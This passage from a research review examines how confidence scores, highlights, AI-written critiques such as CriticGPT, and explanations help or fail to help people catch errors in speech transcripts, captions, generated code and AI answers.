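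*Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) reports that such overconfidence is common in modern automatic speech recognition (ASR). Much of it comes from training, which rewards the network for raising the probability of the right word even when that word is already far ahead. A large network gets nearly all of its training recordings right, so its probabilities move towards 1. They stay extreme on new recordings, where it makes more mistakes. The network also predicts each word partly from the words before it, so a wrong word that suits the sentence can score highly.

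The usual remedy is temperature scaling, which Chuan Guo and colleagues examined in a 2017 paper on calibration. The developer divides every raw score by the same number, the temperature *T*, before applying softmax:

probability of candidate 1 = exp(*z*₁/*T*) / (exp(*z*₁/*T*) + exp(*z*₂/*T*) + …)

A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together. The developer tries different temperatures on recordings with known transcripts and keeps the one that makes the confidences best match how often the words are right. At a temperature of 2, the confidence in "fifty" falls from 0.95 to 0.82. "Fifty" is still the top candidate, so the transcript doesn't change.

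The program would now underline "fifty", but also many correct words whose confidence has fallen below 0.9. If the designer lowers the threshold until the page has as many underlines as before, the program will underline almost the same words. With two candidates per word, it would underline exactly the same words, because changing the temperature changes the confidences but not their order. Temperature scaling therefore helps a program that displays "82% sure", but does little to separate wrong words from right ones. A temperature that suits clear recordings may also be wrong for noisy ones. Kuhn and colleagues cite research suggesting that confidence scores get less reliable as transcripts get worse, which is when an editor most needs them.

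Ordinary word scores cover only the words the recogniser wrote, so changing the temperature cannot help with a missing word. If a doctor says "do not take this with alcohol" and the recogniser drops "not", the transcript has no word there to score or underline. Some researchers have tried to predict such gaps from the surrounding words.

### How well confidence finds errors

Kuhn and colleagues ran nine recognisers on 90 three-minute English recordings and compared the transcripts with correct ones. The usual measure of a recogniser's mistakes is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

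| Recogniser | Word error rate | Average confidence | Precision | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speechmatics | 5% | 0.99 | 49% | 50% |
| AssemblyAI | 6% | 0.92 | 46% | 36% |
| Amazon | 8% | 0.98 | 52% | 56% |
| Rev AI | 8% | 0.95 | 49% | 64% |
| Whisper | 8% | 0.94 | 48% | 54% |
| Deepgram | 12% | 0.94 | 55% | 59% |
| SpeechText.AI | 13% | 0.98 | 54% | 41% |
| IBM | 15% | 0.87 | 52% | 60% |
| Google | 24% | 0.94 | 41% | 50% |

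About half of the flags were false, and about half of the errors went unflagged. Google's and SpeechText.AI's scores were clearly too high on average. AssemblyAI's were not, yet it had the lowest hit rate, so a well-calibrated average is little evidence that the low scores fall on the right words.

These results are also better than an editor would get in practice, because Kuhn and colleagues used the correct text to find the threshold with the highest F1 for each transcript. For Whisper, an OpenAI model, the best threshold averaged 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.22, so a threshold that suits one recording may be far from the best one for the next.

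The hit rates also leave out words missing from the transcripts. Together, the nine recognisers dropped 7,489 words, which is very roughly 18% of all errors. Counting these as misses would lower the average hit rate from 52% to about 43%.

The scores do help distinguish wrong words from right ones. Given one of each at random, most recognisers gave the wrong word a lower score about 80% to 87% of the time (the range for all nine was 68% to 87%). Semantic entropy ranked answers to factual questions about as well. Precision is low mainly because errors are rare, as in the opening section's table. For Whisper, if about 5% of the correct words are wrongly flagged, about half of the flags are false.

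Confidence scores were a better guide to the accuracy of whole transcripts than of individual words. For most of the recognisers, a low average score was strongly associated with a high word error rate. An organisation with hundreds of recordings and few editors might do better using the scores to choose which transcripts to correct than to underline doubtful words.

### Correcting transcripts live

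For the user study, Kuhn and colleagues recruited 36 native German speakers with no hearing impairment. Each person corrected three Whisper transcripts with word error rates of about 6%: one without underlines, one underlined at a balanced threshold and one at a very high threshold. The order of the three versions varied. Participants edited while the recording played and could not replay it. They had been told in the program that some underlined words would be right and that some words without underlines would be wrong.

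| | No underlines | Balanced | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words underlined | None | About 4% | 13–21% |
| Reduction in word error rate | 47% | 48% | 45% |
| Usefulness of underlines (1–7) | – | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Times chosen as favourite | 16 | 18 | 4 |

The differences in the second row could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.767). A rough 95% interval for the effect of balanced underlining runs from a loss of 6 percentage points to a gain of 8. A typical transcript had about 28 errors, so a gain of more than two or three corrections per transcript is unlikely, but the experiment can't rule out a smaller one.

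With balanced underlining, the odds that a participant changed an error were 2.64 times higher if it was underlined. With heavy underlining they were 1.31 times higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The underlines may not have caused all of this association, since words the recogniser marks as doubtful may also sound obviously wrong to a listener. But if the underlines did attract attention, they probably drew some of it away from the unmarked errors. For example, if a third of the errors were underlined, a ratio of 2.64 would mean that people fixed about 64% of the marked errors and 40% of the unmarked ones, which comes to the same total as without underlines.

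Participants' opinions were divided. The favourites in the table, plus two people with no preference, add up to 40 rather than the 36 who took part, so some people may have chosen two versions. Balanced underlines were rated 4.1 for usefulness, almost exactly the middle of a scale from "very irritating" to "very helpful", though Kuhn and colleagues describe the rating as positive. Of the 16 people who commented on the underlines, ten found them irritating and seven had started to ignore them. Ignoring them was reasonable if about half the underlines were false, as in the English tests.

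### Why the underlines made no difference

The most likely explanation is that participants got better evidence from listening. A low score means the recogniser had trouble making out a word, but the participant had just heard the same word, usually more clearly. Listening also let participants check words that weren't underlined and notice missing words. The formula in the opening section assumes that people check only what is flagged, whereas these participants were checking everything against better evidence, so a flag could add little.

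Kuhn and colleagues did not test this explanation, which would require some participants to correct transcripts without sound. The explanation is also incomplete, because participants left about half of the errors uncorrected. They probably lacked the time to fix many of these. The recordings averaged about 155 words a minute, so an error appeared every six or seven seconds, and participants could not pause to type. Underlining doesn't make typing faster. In a 2006 experiment with voicemail transcripts, which Kuhn and colleagues cite, highlighting doubtful words slightly improved people's corrections but did not speed them up.

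The detector may also have been too weak, and the experiment had no oracle condition to rule that out. Kuhn and colleagues expect underlines to be ineffective even for editors who can replay the recording. That is less certain, because such an editor could use the underlines to choose which few seconds to replay, and might save time even without catching more errors.

*Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (Nowrin and Vertanen, 2025) reports a more encouraging result from a task where the evidence was harder to use. The 48 participants read sentences aloud, and a synthetic voice read back Google's transcript. They heard this once and decided whether it matched the original. They were right 80% of the time when the voice spoke at normal speed, 76% when it always spoke slowly, and 85% when it slowed down only for sentences the recogniser had given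 low confidence scores.

Only the improvement over normal speed, from 76% to 85%, was statistically significant, and a designer would care more about that than about how slowing compares with other warnings. A beep before each low-confidence sentence carried the same warning as slower speech, but participants who heard it were right only 79% of the time. Slower speech may have done better because it also makes the words easier to check, although the difference between slowing and beeping could be chance.

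### Marked captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing readers

A deaf person who follows a meeting through captions has much less to check them against. Arroyo Chavez, Feanny and colleagues (2024), in *How Users Experience Closed Captions on Live Television*, point out that caption readers don't know what the speaker intended to say, so they must find and fix errors from context. An underline could therefore give a deaf reader new information, but the reader would still have to work out the right word, with little time to do so. Television guidelines assume that an average deaf or hard-of-hearing viewer reads about 140 words a minute, which is slower than many people talk, and the viewer also has to watch the speaker.

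Larwan Berke, a deaf computer scientist, led the largest study of such markings. *Making the Best of Imperfect Automatic Speech Recognition for Captioning One-on-One Meetings* (Berke, Kafle and colleagues, 2017) describes a pilot that tested 12 styles with 21 deaf and hard-of-hearing students and 11 hearing students, and reports no significant results. In the main study, *Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Perspectives on Imperfect Automatic Speech Recognition* (Berke, Caulfield and Huenerfauth, 2017), 107 deaf and hard-of-hearing people watched captioned videos of simulated business meetings. They liked the idea of seeing the recogniser's confidence, but after trying it they preferred the unmarked captions they already knew and worried that changes in the text would distract them.

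According to an online summary of the paper, participants also thought marked captions were less accurate than unmarked ones, although the error rates were the same. The reported word error rate was 23.2%, so lower trust in the captions is not necessarily a bad result, as with the blind participants who heard conflicting image descriptions.

A later study found the opposite preference. Samaradiyakara, Pathirage and colleagues (2025), in *Tailored Real-time AR Captioning Interface for Enhancing Learning Experience*, worked with deaf and hard-of-hearing students in Sri Lanka who read Sinhala captions through augmented-reality glasses, which display text over the wearer's view. Eight students helped design the markings for doubtful words. One suggested a red squiggly line, familiar from word processors, and several liked an angry face beside the word. When 24 students compared five styles, they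 significantly preferred the squiggle and the face to no marking, though they found unmarked captions the least distracting.

Familiarity may explain part of the disagreement, since each group favoured something it knew. The Sri Lankan students also had a teacher to look at. During the design sessions, one of them said that captions showing which words were wrong would make it possible to concentrate on lip-reading instead of puzzling over those words. That student could use the marking as a cue to switch to better evidence, but someone who cannot lip-read, or who is watching a video with no visible speaker, would have to guess from context or ask.

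Neither preference shows that markings help people understand. Samaradiyakara and colleagues collected ratings and rankings but did not test what the students had learned. They also marked every word with a confidence below 0.995, the threshold they attribute to Berke's study. This is even higher than the threshold for heavy underlining in the German experiment, so readers in both studies may have seen many markings on correct words. A fairer test would have fewer markings, an oracle condition and questions about the content.

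Designers can instead highlight the words that are probably right. Kuhn and colleagues cite one study in which this improved deaf readers' confidence and comprehension, and others in which colour-coded text had no significant benefit.

### Hearing people who correct captions

A hearing person can check captions against the sound, which a deaf reader cannot do, and correct them as they appear. *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), by the researchers who ran the underlining experiment, tested this with 20 groups of three hearing volunteers. Each group edited the captions of a ten-minute German science video in a shared document. Every group improved the captions, and the average word error rate fell from 9.3% to 6.2%. It made no significant difference whether the three people worked freely, took turns on separate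 passages or heard the sound at different delays.

Three editors working together seem to have achieved little more than one working alone. Each group removed about four errors a minute, roughly the same as each person in the underlining experiment. The comparison is loose because the recordings differed, but 16 participants complained that their edits conflicted with their teammates'.

Editing also made it hard to follow the video. Editors rated their workload at 44 out of 100, compared with 13 for people who only watched. Editors answered an average of 4 questions about the content correctly, compared with 5.5 for people who only watched, and 33 editors said they couldn't follow the content at all. A participant who corrects captions during a meeting may therefore miss much of it. Kuhn and colleagues recommend having the captions corrected by people who have no other role.

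It is less clear how much deaf readers would gain. Twenty-five deaf and hard-of-hearing people rated captions of the same video at four error rates, and they found those with about 2% or 5% errors significantly easier to understand than those with about 10%. They did not see the volunteers' corrected captions, which had an average error rate of 6.2%, between two of the tested levels. Word error rate may understate the benefit, because people tend to correct the mistakes that matter most. But these readers wanted captions with as little delay as possible, and a correction may arrive after they have read the wrong word. They were also more forgiving of human errors than of a recogniser's.

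Speech recognisers often do badly with deaf people's speech. *EvolveCaptions* (Wu and Jain, 2026) uses corrections made during conversations to improve the recogniser. It lets a hearing partner correct a word in the live captions, or mark it in red if they suspect an error but don't know the right word. The deaf speaker, who knows what they meant, can accept, change or undo each correction. A language model then writes short sentences containing the corrected words, the speaker records them, and the system retrains Whisper on the recordings.

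Twelve deaf and hard-of-hearing people tried this with six hearing partners over five rounds of reading scripts aloud. Between the first and last rounds, the word error rate fell by a median of 27.2%, after an average of five minutes of extra recording. The improvement came from retraining, so it would remain in later conversations even if nobody corrected the captions. Participants found recording and correcting tiring, and whether they would do this work depended on the setting and how much they expected to benefit later.

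## Program code with likely errors marked or criticised by a second model

Programmers can often find out within seconds that a language model's code doesn't work by running it. But a failed run may not show which part is wrong, and some code runs normally but gives a wrong answer. A second channel can help if a code editor highlights the parts most likely to contain an error, or if a second model writes a critique explaining what is wrong. In an experiment with 30 programmers, highlights helped when they were based on what other programmers had changed, but not when they were based on the code-writing model's own probabilities. Critiques find many errors that people miss, but they also report errors that aren't there.

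### Why an improbable word may be right

Like a speech recogniser, a language model gives a probability to each token it writes, which may be a word, a symbol or part of a word. An editing program can highlight the tokens with low probabilities. Suppose a teacher asks for a function that averages a pupil's three lowest scores, and the model writes this:

```python
def average_lowest(scores):
    ranked = sorted(scores, reverse=True)
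    return sum(ranked[:3]) / 3
```

The second line sorts the scores from highest to lowest, so the function averages the three highest. The error is `reverse=True`, but the model might have given it a probability of 0.9, because programmers often rank from the top and the model had just written "ranked". It might have given the name `average_lowest` only 0.2, since dozens of other names would have worked. With these invented figures, a program that highlights everything with a probability below 0.7 marks the harmless name but not the error.

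Better calibration would not solve this, because the probability describes which text usually comes next, not which text the teacher has to change. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) therefore tested a different score, the likelihood that a programmer would edit or delete a token.

### Thirty programmers and two kinds of highlight

The researchers took three short exercises from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews, and had Codex, an OpenAI model, write one flawed solution to each. Nine programmers then corrected the solutions, with six working on each exercise. The "likely edits" version highlighted every token that at least four of the six had changed. The "improbable tokens" version highlighted tokens to which Codex had given a probability below 0.694, a threshold that made the two versions highlight almost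 the same amount of text.

Thirty other programmers, all employees of one large American technology company, did the three exercises, each with a different version. They had ten minutes per exercise. They could run the code at any time, as well as a set of unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the code gives the right answer for particular inputs.

| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
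|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Unit tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens changed | – | 26% | 65% |
| Usefulness of highlights (1–7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Highlighting improbable tokens had no significant benefit on any measure. With likely edits highlighted, participants finished significantly sooner than with improbable tokens highlighted, and they added significantly less code than with no highlights. They also finished 40 seconds sooner than with no highlights, but this difference was not quite significant (*p* = 0.066). The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The time limit probably hid part of the benefit, since 70% of participants ran out of time in each of the other two versions, compared with 44% with likely edits.

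One exercise shows why the generator's probabilities worked so badly. The task called for Python, but Codex wrote much of the solution in the style of Ruby, another programming language. The improbable-token highlights missed the word "end", which closes a block of code in Ruby but is an error in Python, probably because it was a likely next word after several lines of Ruby. They marked correct words instead, such as "def", which begins a function in both languages.

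Participants seem to have judged each highlight on its merits. Highlighting raised the share of tokens they changed in the likely-edits set from 47% without any highlights to 65%, but only from 23% to 26% for improbable tokens.

There is also little evidence that highlighting likely edits made people neglect the rest of the code. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that people left 87% of the unhighlighted tokens unchanged in that version, compared with 79% of all tokens in the version without highlights. But the 79% includes the faulty tokens that were highlighted in the other version. Excluding them, the rate calculated from the paper's averages is about 87% in both versions.

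The likely-edits version was close to an oracle condition, because the highlights came from people who had already corrected the same code. Participants still rated the highlights about neutral for usefulness. Some complained that a highlight didn't tell them whether to delete the code, add to it or rewrite the whole line. A real product would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected yet. Companies that sell coding assistants could train such a predictor on records of what their users change, but it would learn only from errors that users notice, so it wouldn't highlight the ones people usually miss.

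### A critic trained on planted bugs

Unlike a highlight, a written critique can explain what is wrong. In the best-known experiment, reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to quote parts of a program and comment on what is wrong with them. In one example, ChatGPT had written a function that should open files only from the folder "/safedir". The code checked whether a file's location began with those characters, so it would also have opened files in "/safedir-private". CriticGPT warned that someone could exploit similar folder names and suggested a safer Python function.

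To train CriticGPT, OpenAI's contractors first inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one as if they had found it in a review. They aimed for bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. They then compared several critiques of the altered code, rating whether each identified the planted bug, whether it reported bugs that didn't exist, and how good it was overall. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings, then further trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

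Planting the bugs made the ratings more reliable, because the contractors agreed more often on which critique was better when they knew about a specific bug. Critics that McAleese and colleagues trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

The human reviewers in the comparison came from the same pool of contractors. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of 50 minutes on each piece of code. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did. The contractors made fewer comments, and some did not know the Python libraries involved. McAleese and colleagues accept that better human reviewers exist.

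The result was closer on errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, where raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a contractor's 63% of the time. These errors were in the test because a person had already caught each of them, so they were easier for people to catch than the planted ones.

McAleese and colleagues also tested CriticGPT as a second channel by giving contractors its comments to keep, edit, delete or add to. Raters preferred the resulting critiques to those of unaided contractors 60% of the time. Contractors using CriticGPT found about as many of the serious problems as CriticGPT did alone, and invented fewer problems. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, so they contributed mainly by removing false claims. This is not clear complementary performance, because contractors working alone invented even fewer bugs.

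Every program in these comparisons contained a known bug, so the comparisons do not measure how often a critic reports serious bugs in correct programs. In a separate test that gives some idea of this rate, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers, most of them not code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, contractors who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem made the answer substantially worse. Other contractors, who rated "flawless" answers again without a critique, gave similarly low ratings to only 6%. CriticGPT had found flaws that people overlooked, but about three quarters of its reports did not identify a serious one.

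### More bugs found, more bugs invented

A critic that makes more claims will catch more real bugs and invent more false ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance without retraining the model. For each program, their system generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest score:

score = reward model's rating + *m* × number of passages criticised

A critique's score is its rating plus *m* times the number of passages it flags. Suppose one critique has a rating of 1.0 and flags two passages, while another has a rating of 0.4 and flags five. If *m* is 0.1, the first scores higher, with 1.2 against 0.9. If *m* is 0.3, the second scores higher, with 1.9 against 1.6. Raising *m* therefore tends to flag more passages, like lowering the threshold of a detector. McAleese and colleagues did not know which value of *m* would help people most.

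In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe a later OpenAI reviewer and give a rule for when a comment is worth showing. If *p* is the probability that the comment is correct, *S* the cost it saves when it is, *V* the cost of checking it and *F* the additional damage from a false alarm, then:

expected benefit = *p* × *S* − *V* − (1 − *p*) × *F*

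This is positive when *p* is greater than (*V* + *F*)/(*S* + *F*). Unlike the joint-accuracy formula in the opening section, it includes checking time. Suppose a programmer needs 5 minutes to check a comment and loses another 10 if it is a false alarm. If the bug would have taken an hour to track down later, the comment is worth showing when it has more than a 21% chance of being right. For a spelling mistake that would take up only two minutes of her time, the required probability is 125%, so she is better off not seeing the comment even if it is certainly right.

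Trębacz and colleagues chose to have the reviewing model show fewer, more reliable comments, accepting that it would miss more bugs. They reasoned that programmers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms, and it then catches no bugs at all. Individual projects can adjust this balance by giving the model written instructions.

### AI reviewers in daily use

Programmers who share a codebase usually submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague reads before it becomes part of the product. AI reviewers now comment on many of these. According to Trębacz and colleagues, OpenAI's reviewer checked every pull request inside the company in late 2025 and more than 100,000 a day outside it. When it commented, programmers changed their code in 52.7% of cases.

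This is a company's figure about its own product, and a changed line is only a rough sign of a real bug. A programmer may change sound code to satisfy the reviewer, or ignore a comment that was right. Independent results are more mixed. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 22,000 comments by 16 AI review tools in 178 software projects and found that their effectiveness varied widely. Comments were more likely to lead to a change if they were short, contained code, or had been requested manually. The last result may be partly because people who ask for a review probably intend to act on it.

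In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers reported difficulties including missed issues, too many comments, and false comments from tools that had not considered relevant code elsewhere in the project. CriticGPT had the same limitation because it saw only short, self-contained programs. When Trębacz and colleagues let a GPT-5 reviewer read the whole project and run code, it found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Changing *m* cannot achieve both at once. The researchers did not separate the effect of reading more code from that of running it.

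An AI reviewer may also share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code. OpenAI's reviewer and its coding agent are the same underlying model. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that the agent had written entirely, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% for comments on human-written pull requests. In a separate test on bugs that people had already confirmed, the reviewer found a smaller share of the bugs in the agent's code than in human code, and the gap widened when it had less computing time. Shared blind spots could explain the gap, but the agent's bugs may also be harder to find. Because the test includes only known bugs, it cannot reveal any that the agent, the reviewer and people all missed.

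### More code than people can review

Both channels depend on a person having time to look at the marked code or read the critique. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output of pull requests. By April 2026 they had doubled it, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

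There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person commented as a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that a person approved without comment stayed at about half.

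Because the total grew so much, reviewers commented on roughly two thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The company may be unusual in reviewing as much as it does. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites earlier research in which most AI-written pull requests received no review.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Both measures are weak because they would miss undiscovered security holes and code that will be hard to maintain. The study also has no comparison group without automated review, so it cannot show whether the AI reviewers prevented a decline or the missing human reviews had mattered little.

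Going back to thorough human review would take a lot of time. In April 2026, the average active developer at this company wrote 44 pull requests a month. If a colleague spent 50 minutes on each, as OpenAI's contractors did on much simpler code, reviewing one developer's work would take about 37 hours a month. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a clean automated review as a guarantee of safety. Reviewers with long queues have a strong incentive to do so.

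### Running tests

Tests take little human time once written, and they check what the code does. A test of the teacher's function might supply the scores 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 and expect 20. The function returns 50, so the test fails, however probable `reverse=True` was. A failed test can be a false alarm if its author got the expected answer wrong, but the expected answer is easier to check than most of a critic's claims.

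A test covers only the inputs its author thought of. If a pupil has exactly three scores, the three highest are also the three lowest, so the faulty function passes. If a pupil has only two scores, 60 and 80, even a version that sorts correctly returns 46.7 instead of 70, because it always divides by 3.

In one exercise in the highlighting experiment, Codex's code converted numbers to base 7 but added a stray 0 to every answer. Deleting the 0 made the code pass all the unit tests, but it still failed in a special case that the tests didn't cover. Eight of the 30 participants submitted the code with this remaining error, in similar proportions with and without highlights. Those who saw likely edits highlighted submitted it soonest, after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 minutes with no highlights and 9.1 with improbable tokens highlighted. These numbers are tiny, but they fit with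 several participants saying in interviews that they took code without a highlight to be correct. The code to handle the special case was missing, so there was nothing to highlight, as with a word dropped from a transcript, but a written critique could at least mention the omission.

A failed test also does not show how to repair the code. All participants in that experiment could run the tests whenever they liked, but the final code they wrote without highlights passed only 38% of the tests. The likely-edits highlights helped people find the errors in code they already knew was wrong.

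Critiques were least useful on hard problems where tests already existed. McAleese and colleagues paired solutions to programming-contest problems so that one passed the contest's automated tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code, and critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help them.

A critique can be more useful for deciding what to test. Ordinary tests of the "/safedir" function would try one file inside the folder and one in an unrelated folder, and both would pass. CriticGPT's comment suggests a third test, with a file in "/safedir-private", which would fail. If the reported bug didn't exist, that test would pass too, and the programmer could dismiss the comment without studying the code. She still has to decide for herself what the right result is. If she leaves that decision to the model that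 wrote the teacher's function, it may misread "lowest" again and write a test that expects 50.

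## Explanations and sources beside an AI's answer

A critic such as CriticGPT gives reasons to doubt an output, but AI systems more often give reasons to believe their own answers, such as a highlighted phrase, a short argument or a quotation. Designers hope people will accept the answer when the reasons are good and reject it when they are bad. In the best-known experiment on this idea, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. Explanations seem to help more when they let people check the answer, as a passage from a reliable encyclopedia does for a question about a date.

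### An AI about as accurate as its users

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed earlier experiments in which people made better decisions with an AI that explained its advice. In these experiments, the AI alone was more accurate than people, with or without its advice. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, accuracy was 51% for people alone, 87% for the AI alone, and 75% for people with the AI's advice. People would have done better by accepting every AI answer, so their improvement doesn't show that the explanations taught them when to trust the AI.

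Bansal and colleagues therefore chose three tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. In two, participants decided whether a beer or book review was mostly positive or mostly negative. In pilot tests, people were right 87% of the time on beer and 85% on books. The researchers picked 50 reviews of each kind so that the AI, a fine-tuned RoBERTa language model, was right on 42 of each 50 (84%). The third task used 20 multiple-choice logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), on which people averaged 67% and the AI 65%.

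The researchers recruited 1,626 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and about 100 per group remained after screening. Some worked without the AI. The others saw the AI's answer and its confidence before they decided, and most also saw an explanation. For reviews, the simplest explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI's verdict. Another version also highlighted words that favoured the opposite verdict, in a different colour. An adaptive version showed this opposing evidence only when the AI's confidence was below a threshold.

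Poor explanations could have skewed the results, so one of the researchers also chose highlights by hand. The LSAT explanations were all handmade, based on a book that prepares students for the test. These handmade explanations served the same purpose as an oracle condition. Participants learned after each decision whether they had been right. For the reviews, they earned a bonus if they scored above 90%, which they could not do by copying the AI.

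In every condition where people worked with the AI, they did better than both the AI alone and people alone, a result known as complementary performance. On beer reviews, people alone averaged 82% accuracy, the AI 84%, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence 89%. People who also saw an explanation averaged 88%, and no type of explanation, including the handmade ones, produced a significant improvement on any task. HEAR's developers contrast their own experiment with this one, in which people reached complementary performance without needing explanations.

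The confidence scores were already a fairly good second channel. In each set of reviews, seven of the AI's eight errors were among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident. If a participant accepted the AI's other 25 answers, she would get 24 of them right. If she judged the 25 low-confidence reviews herself, with the 82% accuracy of people working alone, she would get 20 or 21 of those right. Her overall accuracy would be 89%, the same as the participants' average. This calculation is probably a little generous, since reviews that are hard for the AI may be hard for her too. But it shows that an explanation could add little unless it helped people judge the low-confidence reviews or find the one error among the high-confidence answers.

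### More persuasive, right or wrong

On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer were right more often when the AI was right and less often when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. The AI was right on 42 beer reviews and wrong on eight, so a gain of one percentage point on the 42 offsets a loss of about five points on the eight. Average accuracy over all 50 reviews can therefore hide a large increase in overreliance.

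For example, the AI wrongly judged one book review positive, with 63% confidence, and highlighted its most positive sentence. Someone who stopped reading there could easily miss the negative ending. Some participants did use the explanations to read faster. Of the 409 written comments the researchers analysed, 29 mentioned doing this, and only 17 mentioned using the explanations to check the AI's reasoning.

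The books were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book, people who saw an explanation of its answer were right about 5% more often than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these errors were obvious to people, who then learned to trust the AI less. This is uncertain because the AI made only eight errors in each set of reviews and seven on the LSAT questions.

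Participants liked the best-made explanations, but their decisions were no more accurate with them. When the AI helped with beer reviews, 70% of those who saw handmade adaptive highlights found its help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence.

The tasks were short and needed no special knowledge, so doctors or lawyers might respond differently. Overreliance could well be worse outside the experiment, because most users don't find out immediately whether they were right and so have less chance to learn that a confident explanation can be wrong.

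### Mazes and medical scans

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a reason for these results. Fok and Weld, who had both worked on the experiment with reviews, argue that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets her verify the AI's answer.

Their main example is a maze. A person asks the AI whether a path leads from the entrance to the exit, and it answers "yes". If she sees only this answer, she must either trust it or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the path, she can check in seconds that it doesn't cross a wall, though finding a path may take minutes. Computer scientists know many problems like this, whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check.

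Suppose a person needs five minutes to solve a maze and 20 seconds to check a path drawn by an AI. If the AI's path is correct 80% of the time, she spends an average of 80 seconds per maze, 20 on checking and 60 on the mazes she has to solve herself. Even if the AI is right only 20% of the time, she averages 260 seconds instead of the 300 she would need without it, and its errors do no harm because she catches them all.

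A checkable explanation lets a person tell almost perfectly whether the AI's answer is right. The opening section's formula for joint accuracy then simplifies to *a* + (1 − *a*) × *q*, where *a* is the AI's accuracy and *q* is hers on the items she redoes. Fok and Weld apply this to an AI that sorts images into a thousand categories and is right 10% of the time. A person who is right 80% of the time on her own would reach 82% with its help if she could always recognise a right answer.

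Even in the maze, a drawn path can only confirm that there is a way out. If the path goes through a wall, the AI has made a mistake, but there may still be another way out. A small change to the question can also make the same explanation useless. If there are three exits and the AI has to name the nearest, a path to that exit doesn't show that the other two are farther away. Fok and Weld expect showing the shortest path to each of the three would help, though they haven't tested this.

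A medical scan is more typical of the decisions people want an AI's advice on. Suppose an AI reports lung cancer and highlights the part of the scan that most influenced it. If the highlight is outside the lung, the doctor has good reason to doubt the result. But the patient may have cancer somewhere else, so the doctor might reject a correct diagnosis because the AI gave a faulty reason for it. If the highlight is on a shadow inside the lung, the doctor still has to decide whether the shadow is cancer, which was the original question.

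For some decisions, no explanation could let people check the AI's answer. Several experiments that Fok and Weld reviewed asked people to predict whether a defendant would commit another crime. An AI can list the facts that influenced its prediction, but the outcome also depends on events that haven't happened yet.

The two researchers also question the common goal of making explanations faithful, meaning that they describe how the AI reached its answer. A faithful explanation helps an engineer who wants to know whether the AI will work on new data, but an accurate list of a model's thousands of numerical weights is useless to someone deciding about a single case. A path through the maze helps that person even if the AI found the exit another way and drew the path afterwards.

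To support their argument, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanations made the AI's answer checkable in five cases, and people and AI reached complementary performance in all five. They reached it in only three of the other 24, and in those three people did as well when shown only the AI's answer and confidence. The three include both tasks from the experiment with reviews and LSAT questions.

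This result is suspiciously neat. The researchers themselves decided which explanations were checkable, apparently knowing the outcomes, and the tasks differed in many other ways. A stronger test would give people the same questions and AI, and vary only whether the explanation made the answer checkable. Still, the argument fits the cases in the earlier sections. People benefited little from highlighted words in a Spanish text they could not read, and more from a backtranslation, which they could compare with the original.

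### What a quotation can verify

Sources are the most familiar checkable explanation for an AI that answers questions. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that is asked where Albert Einstein was born. It answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in an encyclopedia article that gives his birthplace. A reader who trusts the encyclopedia can check the answer by reading that sentence. Two of the five successful cases they list were experiments with trivia questions and questions about Wikipedia articles.

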